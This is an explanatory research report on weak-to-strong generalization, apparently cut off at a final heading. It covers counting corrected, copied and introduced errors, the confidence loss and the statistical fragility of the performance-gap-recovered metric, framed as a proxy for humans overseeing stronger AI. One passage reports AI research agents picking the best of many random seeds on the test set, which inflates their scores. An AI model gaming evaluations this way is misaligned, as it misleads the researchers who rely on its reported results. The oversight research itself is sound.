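# Measuring how much a strong model corrects its weak supervisor's errors

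## Training a strong model on weak labels

A capable model trained only on the answers of a less capable one often becomes more accurate than the model that supplied them. This is called weak-to-strong generalization. The less capable model is the weak supervisor, its answers are the weak labels, and the model trained on them is the strong student. A student that is more accurate than its supervisor must be right on at least some examples where the supervisor is wrong, even though nobody told it which examples those were. This report examines how much of this correction happens and whether anyone can measure it without already knowing the right answers.

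*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced both the term and the standard experiment. The researchers were worried about human supervision, because developers steer AI models largely by having people rate outputs and reinforcing the ones they rate highly. This works only while raters can tell good output from bad. If an assistant writes a million lines of complicated code, no rater can reliably judge whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run. No such assistant existed in 2023, and nobody could have graded its work if it had. The researchers therefore used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the system too advanced for humans to judge, and tested them on tasks with known answers.

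Researchers still use this stand-in. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes it and adds that overseeing smarter-than-human models may not remain theoretical for much longer.

### The procedure

The experiment needs a task, a dataset with true labels, and two pretrained models of different ability. "Fine-tuning" below means training a pretrained model further on one task.

1. Split the dataset in half. Burns and colleagues kept related examples together, so that two candidate answers to one question never landed in different halves.
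2. Fine-tune the small model on the true labels of the first half. This produces the weak supervisor.
3. Let the supervisor predict the answers for the second half. These predictions, errors included, are the weak labels.
4. Fine-tune the large model on the second half, with the weak labels in place of the true ones. This produces the strong student.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on true labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling.

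The split matters because the supervisor was trained on the correct answers to the first half and could partly repeat them, so its labels there would overstate its ability. On the second half, it has to generalize from its training.

All the models, including the supervisor, then answer a held-out test set of examples that none of them trained on. The supervisor and student can be compared on each example as well as by their total scores.

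A small image experiment by Burns and colleagues shows the three resulting numbers. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were simple linear classifiers on top of DINO, a family of vision models whose pretraining used no labels at all. With 40,000 weakly labeled images for training and 10,000 for testing, AlexNet scored 56.6%, the student built on the larger DINO model 64.2%, and the same student with true labels 74.9%. The gain is 7.6 percentage points, out of 18.3 that were there to be had. (The ratio of the two, about 0.42, is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, the field's usual headline figure.)

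The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They covered three kinds of task: 22 language datasets, converted to balanced yes-or-no questions so that guessing scores 50%; chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best first move; and the human preference comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which score candidate replies. Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination, but the margins varied widely.

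More recent work keeps the same basic setup but changes the models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues use Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base, with a separate training split for each model. They test on two held-out sets, one that resembles the training data and one that differs from it in source or difficulty.

The gain depends only on the supervisor and the student. The ceiling model shows how large the gain could have been, but researchers can train it only because they have true labels, which they would not have in the situation the experiment simulates.

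### Labels and losses

A hard label is a single answer, while a soft label gives a probability for each possible answer and so also shows how uncertain the supervisor is. For example, "70% yes" and "99% yes" are different soft labels, but both become the hard label "yes". Burns and colleagues trained on soft labels for the language tasks and on hard labels for chess, using the supervisor's single most likely move.

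A loss function turns the mismatch between a prediction and a label into a number, which training then pushes down. Write $y$ for the true answer to an example, $w$ for the supervisor's answer and $s$ for the student's. For numerical answers the usual choice is squared loss, $(s-w)^2$. For classification it is cross-entropy,

$$-\sum_k w_k \log s_k,$$

where $w_k$ and $s_k$ are the probabilities that supervisor and student give to class $k$. For a fixed soft label, cross-entropy is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the supervisor's. In both formulas the student trains against $w$. To grade it, one replaces $w$ with $y$, and nearly every difficulty in measuring correction comes from that replacement.

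### Why a gain is surprising, and why it happens anyway

The student's training never uses the true answer $y$. The student minimizes its training objective by reproducing every weak label, including the wrong ones. If it also did this on new examples, it would score exactly the same as its supervisor. Burns and colleagues expect this outcome as the amount of training data grows without limit.

Training shrinks the distance between student and supervisor, yet Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, tie the student's gain to the distance that remains, which they call misfit. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, describe this as a trade-off. The student has to imitate the supervisor because it has no other source of information about the task labels,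 but if it imitates the supervisor exactly, it can't improve on it.

Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that pretraining has already given the large model internal representations of many tasks, probably including this one. The weak labels then only have to indicate which existing ability is wanted, rather than teach the task, and labels that are right most of the time may be enough for that. Drawing out an existing ability in this way is usually called elicitation.

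Burns and colleagues found some direct evidence that training a model on flawed labels can make the correct answer easier to read off from its activations. They first used true labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes only the model's internal activations as input. Its accuracy averaged 72% over a subset of the language tasks. After they fine-tuned the model on weak labels, a new probe trained on true labels reached 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%.

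If a student outperforms its supervisor because of its pretraining, the gain should depend on how much pretraining it has had. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using hundreds of snapshots saved during the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, two openly published families of language models. Only students that started from later snapshots outperformed their supervisors, and the transition was fairly sharp.

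Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of the elicitation account for a two-layer neural network. In their model, pretraining has narrowed each task to a subspace of dimension $s$ within a much larger input space of dimension $d$, but has not found the one direction in that subspace that matters (here $s$ is a number of dimensions, not the student's answer). Weak labels are enough to find that direction, and the number of training steps grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$, regardless of $d$. The result depends heavily on the assumption that pretraining supplies the right subspace. The proof shows that elicitation can work, but it doesn't establish that elicitation is what happens inside GPT-4.

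Preparation is not strictly necessary. Other theorists have obtained a gain by giving the student more capacity than the supervisor, by regularizing it more heavily (penalizing complicated solutions), or by stopping its training early. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, remove all of these advantages. Their supervisor and student are linear regressions with the same inputs and the same training rule, both run to full convergence. The student can still outperform the supervisor because it is trained on only a finite number $m$ of weak labels. When $m$ is smaller than the number of parameters, the training rule confines the student to an $m$-dimensional slice of the possible solutions, where it cannot reproduce the supervisor exactly. For suitable $m$, the student loses more of the supervisor's error than of its signal. With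 too few labels it loses too much signal, and with too many it can inherit the supervisor's errors. The range of $m$ that works depends on the noise level and on how the variation in the inputs is distributed.

So a gain alone doesn't prove that the student "knew" the task beforehand. The accounts all involve a kind of filtering. As Li and Cai (2026) summarize it in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, the student inherits the parts of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may lose the rest.

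Using a small model in place of a human supervisor may make the measured gains too high. A large language model was trained on a vast amount of human writing and may find human mistakes easy to predict, but it has had much less training in predicting a smaller model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues concede that the strong model may therefore avoid copying its supervisor's errors more easily in their experiments than it will with human supervisors.

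### What there is to measure

When true labels are available for the test set, the gain is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's, but the same gain can come from different mixes of corrected and new errors. Suppose that, on 100 yes-or-no test questions, the supervisor gets 30 wrong and the student gets 25 wrong. The student may have corrected five of the supervisor's errors and copied the other 25, without adding any of its own. Or it may have corrected 20, copied ten, and introduced 15 errors on questions that the supervisor had answered correctly. Both students have a gain of five points, but the first disagrees with its supervisor on only five questions and is close to a copy of it, while the second disagrees on 35 and has learned something rather different. An evaluation with true labels should therefore count both the errors the student corrected and the errors it introduced.

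Without true labels, the 30 and the 25 are both unknown. An evaluator can see only the inputs, the weak labels and the student's answers, and can count how often the two models disagree, say on 35 questions out of 100. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of two disagreeing models is right, but the count doesn't show which, so the gain could be anywhere from minus 35 to plus 35 points. The problem is what, if anything, an evaluator can infer about the gain from the disagreement. In 2023, Burns and colleagues left open whether anyone could reliably estimate a student's error without labels.

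For squared loss, a line of algebra separates the two parts. Averaging over examples (the symbol $\mathbb{E}$), the supervisor's error minus the student's error is

$$\mathbb{E}(w-y)^2-\mathbb{E}(s-y)^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,w^2-\mathbb{E}\,s^2}_{\text{visible}}\;-\;2\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,(w-s)\,]}_{\text{needs the truth}}.$$

Anyone with enough unlabeled examples can compute the visible part. The other part measures how closely the difference between the two models aligns with the true answer. Li and Cai derive a more general form of this identity, for several supervisors, and give a small example in which the other part alone determines the result.

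Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be three independent coin flips, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. The supervisor outputs $w = 2a+b+c$. The student can represent $a$ and $b$ but not $c$, so it learns $s = 2a+b$. We consider two possibilities for the true label.

| | True answer | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | $\tfrac12 a + c$ | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| World 2 | $-\tfrac12 a - c$ | 11.25 | 8.25 | +3 |

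The inputs, the weak labels and the student are identical in both worlds, and so is the average squared distance between student and supervisor, which is 1. Dropping the component $c$ harms the student in World 1, where $c$ was part of the truth, but helps it in World 2, where the supervisor had the sign of $c$ backwards. Even unlimited unlabeled data would not distinguish the two worlds, so no general method can determine the gain from the disagreement alone. Methods that also use an assumption about the supervisor's errors, or a few trusted labels (labels known to be correct), remain possible.

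### Two things called noise

The word "noise" turns up in this literature in two senses that are easy to run together.

Weak labels can contain both random and systematic errors. Random errors fall on examples by chance, so they give the student no pattern to learn, and with enough examples they tend to average out. Systematic errors follow a pattern in the input, which the student can learn like any other. Burns and colleagues compared the two on SciQ, a set of science questions. When they flipped true labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as a weak supervisor's, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. When labels of the same accuracy came from a classifier that the student could imitate perfectly, the student hardly improved on them.

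The other is noise in the student. Retraining the same model with a different random seed or a different sample of the data changes some of its answers, even if its overall accuracy barely moves. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) measured this in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* by training classifiers on independent resamples of the same training set for each of nine chemistry benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, two such classifiers differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points in accuracy on average, yet gave different answers on 8.0 to 21.8% of the test molecules. These were small networks trained from scratch on a few hundred to a few thousand molecules, so the percentages may not carry over to a fine-tuned language model, but the effect probably does. This means that some of the disagreement between a student and its supervisor, including some of the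 apparent corrections, would come out differently on a second run. Xu and colleagues allow for this in their theory by averaging over the randomness in both models instead of analysing one fixed pair.

Random variation between student training runs can also be mistaken for progress. Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong training methods and let them request unlimited test scores. In an extreme case, an agent trained students with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best on the test set, and used it to train the next generation. Part of such a score is luck on those test questions, and there is no reason to expect the same luck on new ones.

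## Counting corrected, copied and introduced errors

With true labels for the test set, an evaluator can sort every test example into one of five groups.

| | Student right | Student wrong, same answer | Student wrong, different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor right** | both right ($B$) | – | introduced error ($I$) |
| **Supervisor wrong** | correction ($C$) | copied error ($K$) | both wrong, differently ($E$) |

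Each letter stands for its group's share of the test set, so the five add up to 1. $E$ is zero on yes-or-no questions, because there is only one wrong answer, but it can be large when there are more options. If a photo shows a wolf, the supervisor may answer "husky" and the student "coyote", and that disagreement changes neither model's score.

Sorting errors into corrected, copied and introduced requires the supervisor's answers on the same test examples the student answered, so Burns and colleagues saved weak labels for the test set as well as the training set.

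### Gain and disagreement

The supervisor's accuracy is $A_w = B + I$ and the student's is $A_s = B + C$. The examples that both get right cancel in the difference, which leaves

$$\text{gain} = A_s - A_w = C - I, \qquad D = C + I + E,$$

where $D$ is the disagreement. None of the three terms in $D$ can be negative, so neither $C$ nor $I$ can exceed $D$, and therefore

$$-D \le \text{gain} \le D.$$

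This bound can be computed without true labels. A student that disagrees with its supervisor on 2% of examples can be at most two percentage points more accurate than the supervisor, however capable the student is.

Knowing the supervisor's accuracy can tighten the upper limit, since a student can't correct more errors than the supervisor made. If $D$ is larger than the supervisor's error rate $1-A_w$, the excess must be introduced errors, and the gain is at most $2(1-A_w)-D$. In the earlier example of 100 questions, with 35 disagreements and 30 supervisor errors, at least five of the disagreements are introduced errors, so the gain is at most 25 points instead of 35.

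For yes-or-no questions the relation becomes exact. Let $p$ be the share of disagreements on which the student is right. With $E = 0$ this gives $C = pD$ and $I = (1-p)D$, so

$$\text{gain} = D(2p-1).$$

With two classes, the student gains if $p$, the fraction of disagreements in which it is right, is more than one half. The only unknown in the gain is $p$, which we can estimate by checking a sample of the disagreements. With more than two classes, the student gains if it is right in more of the disagreements than the supervisor is. This can happen with $p$ well below one half if both are wrong in many of the disagreements, as in the husky-and-coyote example.

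### Agreement and copied errors

The two models agree when both are right or when the student copies an error, so agreement is $1-D = B+K$. Substituting $B = A_w - I$ gives

$$K = (1-D) - A_w + I \;\ge\; (1-D) - A_w.$$

The student and supervisor can agree on right answers at most as often as the supervisor is right, so any agreement beyond that must be on wrong answers. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 85% of the time, the student copies the supervisor's errors on at least 15% of the examples.

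The bound can show that a student copied errors, but it can't rule out copying when agreement is at or below the supervisor's accuracy, because introduced errors lower agreement and can offset the copied errors that raise it. Low agreement isn't good in itself, since a perfect student would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right.

### A worked example

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The supervisor answers 700 correctly, and the student gives a different answer on 150. Here are three ways those 150 disagreements could divide between corrected and introduced errors.

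| Corrections | Introduced errors | Both right | Copied errors | Student accuracy | Agreement where supervisor is right | Agreement where supervisor is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30 | 670 | 180 | 79% | 96% | 60% |
| 75 | 75 | 625 | 225 | 70% | 89% | 75% |
| 30 | 120 | 580 | 270 | 61% | 83% | 90% |

Disagreement is 15% in every row, but the student's accuracy ranges from 79% to 61%. (The formula gives the same result for the first row, where $p = 0.8$ and the gain is $0.15 \times 0.6$, or nine points.) Accuracy could range from 85% if every disagreement were a correction to 55% if none were.

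The last two columns split agreement by whether the supervisor was right. A good student agrees with the supervisor's right answers and disagrees with its wrong ones. The student in the third row agrees more often when the supervisor is wrong.

The student in the middle row is only as accurate as its supervisor, but it makes some different errors. It corrected a quarter of the supervisor's errors and gave wrong answers to an equal number of questions that the supervisor had answered correctly. A method that kept the corrections and prevented the new errors would make the student more accurate than its supervisor.

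How much correcting a student must do to come out ahead depends on how good its supervisor already is. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, works this out for a neighbouring problem, in which a language model answers a question again after receiving some new input. The accounts are the same, with "before" and "after" in place of supervisor and student. Let $c = C/(1-A_w)$ be the share of wrong answers that become right, and $\gamma = I/A_w$ the share of right answers that become wrong. Then

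$$\text{gain} = (1-A_w)\,c - A_w\,\gamma,$$

which is positive only if $c$ exceeds $\gamma$ multiplied by $A_w/(1-A_w)$. That multiplier is 3 when the starting accuracy is 75% and 19 when it is 95%.

The student in the first row corrects 40% of its supervisor's errors and spoils 4.3% of its right answers, for a gain of nine points. At the same rates, but with a supervisor that is right 95% of the time, the student would lose two points. The rates would probably change, though, and Reitich stresses that they are specific to a particular combination of models, task and input. In one of his experiments, Llama 3.2 answered 500 arithmetic problems, then answered them again after reading worked solutions by Mistral, another language model. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones. When Mistral read Llama's solutions instead, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong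 answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones.

### Agreement in the OpenAI experiments

Burns and colleagues introduced agreement to weak-to-strong research as a measure of imitation. They recorded how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer on the test set, for every pair of model sizes.

With plain fine-tuning on weak labels, students' agreement with their supervisors was consistently high on the language tasks, chess puzzles and reward-modeling comparisons, and often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. By the inequality above, students whose agreement exceeded their supervisor's accuracy must have copied errors. Nearly all of them were also more accurate than their supervisors, so they corrected some errors while copying others, as in the first row of the worked example.

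For the language tasks and the reward-modeling data, the researchers also split agreement by whether the supervisor was right. Because these tasks have two possible answers, the student's rate of disagreement is the introduced-error rate $\gamma$ when the supervisor is right and the correction rate $c$ when the supervisor is wrong. In chess, a student that departs from a wrong move may choose another wrong move, so low agreement on the supervisor's wrong moves shows less copying but doesn't show how much of the disagreement is correction.

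Larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did, and the difference was greatest where the supervisor was wrong. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, because the larger models had more capacity to reproduce the weak labels and were trained to do so. The researchers saw the same trend when they measured fit by cross-entropy instead of by matching answers. They suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger pretrained models to fit, at least with limited fine-tuning data, and they cite similar reports from knowledge distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs.

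A simpler reading is that larger models more often know the right answer. On a yes-or-no question, a student that doesn't copy an error has corrected it, so the agreement figures can't distinguish a student that fails to learn its supervisor's mistakes from one that has learned them but knows the truth better. The researchers' SciQ test is relevant to the first possibility. Its supervisors used only a subset of the student's own input features, so the student could imitate them perfectly. The student was barely more accurate than these supervisors, and it agreed with them much more often than they were right. How easily a student can represent the errors evidently matters, although agreement still fell short of 100%, which the researchers attribute to finite data and light regularization.

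### The auxiliary confidence loss

If copying holds students back, one remedy is to let the student trust its own answers during training. Burns and colleagues did this with an extra term in the loss, which they call the auxiliary confidence loss. Let $w$ be the supervisor's probability of "yes" on an example and $s$ the student's. Define the student's hardened answer $\hat s_t$ as 1 if $s$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The loss is

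$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(s, w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(s, \hat s_t),$$

where CE is cross-entropy with the second argument as the target. The first term is ordinary training on weak labels. The second rewards the student for being confident in whatever it currently believes. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the whole expression equals ordinary training on a blended label, $(1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,\hat s_t$.

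The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The threshold $t$ changes with each batch of training examples so that exactly half of the student's hardened answers are "yes", which matches the balanced datasets. The researchers report that this balancing made little difference for most model pairs but a significant difference for a few, and that it is practical only for tasks with few classes.

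If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9, the student's hardened answer is 1. Early on, at $\alpha = 0.1$, the blended label is $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.37$, which still pushes the student toward "no". At $\alpha = 0.5$ it is 0.65, which allows the student to keep its answer. Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, the blended label can never fall on the opposite side of one half from the student's hardened answer. The weak labels dominate while the student is learning the task, and afterwards they mostly reduce its confidence.

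On the language tasks, the loss considerably reduced students' agreement with their supervisors, mainly because students copied fewer of their errors. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median performance gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The loss also reduced overfitting to the weak labels, but for smaller students it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

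The formula contains no true label, so the second term strengthens introduced errors as well as corrections. Whether it helps depends on how often the student is right when it disagrees with its supervisor, which is plausibly why large students benefited most. The result also depends on how easily the student can copy its supervisor. When Burns and colleagues added a sentence stating the supervisor's answer to every prompt, the average performance gap recovered was 0.002 with plain fine-tuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with roughly 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks.

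Later tests with other models gave mixed results. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) used the loss as a baseline for its own method, with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-14B as the student. The paper reports these accuracies, in percent, on three sets of yes-or-no questions.

| Supervisor | Dataset | Supervisor alone | Student, plain fine-tuning | Student, confidence loss |
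|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ (science) | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ (reading) | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 |

On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, the loss turned a small gain into a small deficit. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) tests GPT-2 series models on a dataset about harmless replies and reports a slight improvement. That experiment used $\alpha = 0.2$ because small batches made the extra term unstable. These results show that the loss does not help in every setting, but they don't contradict the original finding, because all of these students are much smaller than OpenAI's largest ones.

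### When agreement falls below the student's accuracy

In a handful of settings where the confidence loss worked best, students agreed with their supervisors less often than they agreed with the truth. Burns and colleagues read this as a student that fits the true concept better than the labels it trained on. The counts make the condition precise. Subtracting $A_s = B + C$ from $1-D = B+K$ gives

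$$(1-D) - A_s = K - C,$$

so agreement is below the student's accuracy exactly when the student corrects more errors than it copies. On yes-or-no questions that means it corrects more than half of the supervisor's errors.

None of the three students in the worked example meets this standard. Even the good student agrees with its supervisor on 85% of questions and is right on 79%. A student that corrected 200 of the 300 errors and introduced 30 would meet it, with 77% agreement and 87% accuracy.

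The condition leaves out introduced errors, so meeting it doesn't guarantee a gain. Suppose a student corrects 160 of the supervisor's 300 errors and spoils 200 of its 700 right answers. The student agrees with the weak labels 64% of the time and with the true labels 66% of the time, but its accuracy is still four points below the supervisor's 70%. The comparison measures how well the student avoids the supervisor's mistakes, and has to be read alongside the gain.

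### How often researchers report the counts

Weak-to-strong papers still rarely count corrections and introduced errors separately. They usually report accuracy and the performance gap recovered, as Lang and colleagues do in their tables. The tables in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) give the same measures, and the paper separates correctly from incorrectly labeled examples only in its theoretical appendix. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), which presents a method for selecting reliable weak labels, also reports its main results as accuracies and recovery percentages.

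Accuracies alone don't determine how many errors were corrected or introduced. Reitich shows this for a published test in which GPT-4 revised its answers to 200 school mathematics problems and fell from 191 correct to 183. It may have corrected anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers, and changed anywhere from 8 to 17 right answers to wrong ones. The same arithmetic applies to the BoolQ results above. Plain fine-tuning under the GPT-2 supervisor gained one point, so the student could have corrected errors on 1% of the questions and introduced none, or corrected errors on 35% and introduced them on 34%. We therefore can't tell from the accuracies whether the confidence loss hurt that student by preventing corrections or by adding errors.

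For yes-or-no tasks, one more published number would settle it. Since $C - I$ is the gain and $C + I$ is the disagreement,

$$C = \tfrac12(D + \text{gain}), \qquad I = \tfrac12(D - \text{gain}).$$

Researchers who can compute an accuracy already have the answers they need for these counts. Uzunoğlu and colleagues, for instance, use an exact paired test to compare their students with students trained on true labels, which requires results on individual questions. With more than two classes, researchers also have to report $E$.

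Theorists have distinguished these categories for longer. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) defines one set of examples where the student disagrees with the true labels and another where it disagrees with the weak labels. Examples only in the first set are copied errors, and examples only in the second are corrections. The overlap contains the introduced errors and, with more than two classes, the examples where the two models give different wrong labels.

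Among weak-to-strong experiments, the one by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) comes closest to reporting corrected, copied and introduced errors separately. Their paper, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, is mainly about how similar models are after adjusting for chance agreement. They trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, using the confidence loss, and divided each test set by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model were right. Where only the ceiling model was right, the student corrected the supervisor's error 71.9% of the time, which shows it using ability that the strong model has and the supervisor lacks. Where only the supervisor was right, the student was right 42.2% of the time and introduced an error the other 57.8%.

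If the tasks are yes-or-no questions, as in the original experiments, the two figures can also be compared with each other. When the supervisor and the ceiling model disagree, the student sides with the supervisor 42% of the time if the supervisor is right and 28% of the time if it is wrong. The student is therefore somewhat selective in following its supervisor, even on questions that the ceiling model gets wrong. But it still loses most of the supervisor's advantage on those questions, and total accuracy would not show this loss because the number of corrections is larger.

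Neighbouring fields report such counts more often. Reitich notes that Liu and Meng (2026), who study models that revise their own answers, define an error correction rate and an error introduction rate that coincide with $c$ and $\gamma$. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) trains small models to find names in text, using labels from a large language model. The student is the less capable model here, but the problem of counting errors is the same. The trained models score within about three points of the labeler on all four datasets. For each type of error, an appendix separates the mistakes that coincide with a wrong label from those the small model added.

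The remaining category, $E$, matters most when answers are long. *Verifying Visual Claims Step by Step for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies a student that learns to reason about images from a teacher model. On held-out questions where the teacher had made a verified error, the researchers sorted the student's responses into those that repeated the error, those that were wrong in some other way, and those that were correct. They detected repeated errors by matching words, so they could have missed paraphrased ones. They also found that a student that avoids its teacher's mistake may still go wrong later in the reasoning, so for tasks like this a fall in copied errors can't be counted as an equal rise in corrections.

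## The fraction of the performance gap recovered and its reliability

A nine-point gain is impressive if the strong model could have gained ten points, and less so if it could have gained forty. Performance gap recovered (PGR) puts the gain on that scale. Write $A_c$ for the accuracy of the strong ceiling. Then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_s - A_w}{A_c - A_w} = \frac{C - I}{A_c - A_w}.$$

If the supervisor scores 70%, the student scores 79% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has gained nine of the 20 available points, so PGR is 45%.

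A PGR of 0 means that the student is exactly as accurate as its supervisor, either because it copied every answer or because it corrected as many errors as it introduced. A PGR of 1 means that the student is as accurate as the ceiling, which is the model trained on true labels. A negative value means that the student is less accurate than its supervisor, and a value above 1 means that it is more accurate than the ceiling. These interpretations assume that the ceiling is more accurate than the supervisor. If the supervisor scores 80%, the ceiling 78% and the student 76%, the PGR is 2 even though the student is the least accurate of the three.

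*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) expresses the same ratio in terms of excess risk, which is the expected loss minus the lowest achievable expected loss. For a given loss function, the ratio stays the same because the lowest achievable loss cancels out. Switching to a different loss or metric changes the ratio, so a PGR computed from accuracies is not comparable to one computed from cross-entropies.

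### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues found that the size of PGR and its trend with model size depended on the task. With plain fine-tuning on the 22 language tasks, median PGR was above 20% even for very weak supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students. It rose as either model grew. In chess, PGR was close to zero for the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew. On the reward-modeling comparisons, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even for models close in size.

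The chess trend is the worrying one because the experiment is meant to study very large differences in ability. The researchers tried to avoid a single large jump by bootstrapping through two intermediate model sizes, training each model on labels from the one before. This raised PGR in chess, especially for the larger students, but helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

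For reward modeling, the researchers had more success with an extra training step. Before the student saw any weak labels, it learned to predict the text of the conversations and candidate replies, without being told which replies people preferred. This step raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. It also improves a model trained on true labels, so the researchers applied it to the ceiling model too. Otherwise they would have credited a general improvement in the strong model to weak supervision.

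The student with the higher PGR isn't always the better one to use. In the image experiment, the student built on the larger DINO model reached 64.2% accuracy, for a PGR of 42%. The student built on the smaller one reached only 60.7%, but its ceiling was only 63.7%, so its PGR was higher, at 58%.

### A small gap magnifies sampling error

PGR divides one noisy estimate by another. To see how noisy the gain is, score each test item $+1$ for a correction, $-1$ for an introduced error and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gain, and on yes-or-no questions its standard error over $n$ items is

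$$\text{SE}(\text{gain}) = \sqrt{\frac{D - \text{gain}^2}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 questions and 15% disagreement, as in the earlier worked example, the standard error of the gain is about 1.2 points. If the gain is one point and the gap between supervisor and ceiling is two, dividing by the gap gives a PGR of 50% with a standard error of about 60 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly −70% to 170%, so the student could be anywhere from less accurate than its supervisor to more accurate than the ceiling. With a gap of 20 points, the standard error of the PGR would be only about six points.

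The number of test items needed for a given standard error of PGR grows with the inverse square of the performance gap. At 15% disagreement, a standard error of ten points requires about 375 items when the gap is 20 points and about 37,500 when it is two points.

Even this is optimistic, because it treats the gap as exactly known. If the ceiling model also disagrees with the supervisor on 15% of the questions, the measured gap is two points plus or minus 1.2, and about one test set in 20 would put the ceiling at or below the supervisor. The ratio then changes sign or grows without bound. Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty, which a larger test set does not reduce. When the gap is small, reporting the gain and the gap with separate error bars is more informative than reporting their ratio.

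*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, defines PGR as the ratio or zero, whichever is larger. This hides cases in which training on weak labels did harm, and it biases averages upward. If the true gain in the two-point example were zero, the estimated PGR would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 60 points. Replacing the negative estimates with zeros would then make the method appear to recover about 24% of the gap on average.

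### Averaging over tasks

Averaging over many tasks reduces noise in principle, but a single task with a tiny performance gap can dominate an average of ratios.

| Task | Gap (points) | Gain (points) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| B | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| C | 1 | −2 | −200% |

The mean PGR is −35%, although the student gained 14 points on tasks A and B and lost only two on task C. The median is 45%. Dividing the sum of the gains by the sum of the gaps gives 39%. Burns and colleagues used medians for the language tasks, which limits the effect of a task like C but also leaves out how low its PGR was.

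Goel and colleagues average accuracies instead of ratios. Across all their runs, the strong models averaged 75.1% accuracy before weak-to-strong training. On average, the supervisors scored 4.1 points above that, the trained students 7.4 and the ceiling models 11.2. The students therefore recovered 3.3 of the 7.1 points between the supervisors and the ceiling models, a pooled PGR of 46%.

Researchers can reasonably drop tasks with almost no performance gap to recover, but they should decide this from the size of the gap. Dropping a task because its PGR looks extreme would remove real failures as well as noisy results.

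### Is the ceiling a maximum?

Burns and colleagues intended the ceiling to represent everything the strong model knows about a task, but it is the score of one model, trained in one way on a limited number of labels. That score can be too high or too low.

The estimated ceiling may be too low, because a supervisor sometimes has knowledge that the strong model lacks. When Goel and colleagues count that knowledge too, their estimate of the ceiling rises from 11.2 to 14.1 points above the starting accuracy, and the pooled PGR for the same students falls from 46% to 33%.

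The labels used to train the ceiling model may also contain mistakes. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 models on labels the models had generated themselves. On Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot replies, this gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for fine-tuning on human labels. Each training label came from one person, whereas the test labels were majority votes among four. If the model trained on human labels were used as the ceiling, the PGR would be above 1 for any supervisor that scored below 65.5%.

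The ceiling, on the other hand, may overstate what the strong model already knew. Training on thousands of true labels can teach a model something new as well as draw out existing knowledge, and the ceiling model's accuracy doesn't separate the two effects. A student with a PGR of 70% may therefore have used all of its relevant knowledge.

### The strong model without weak labels

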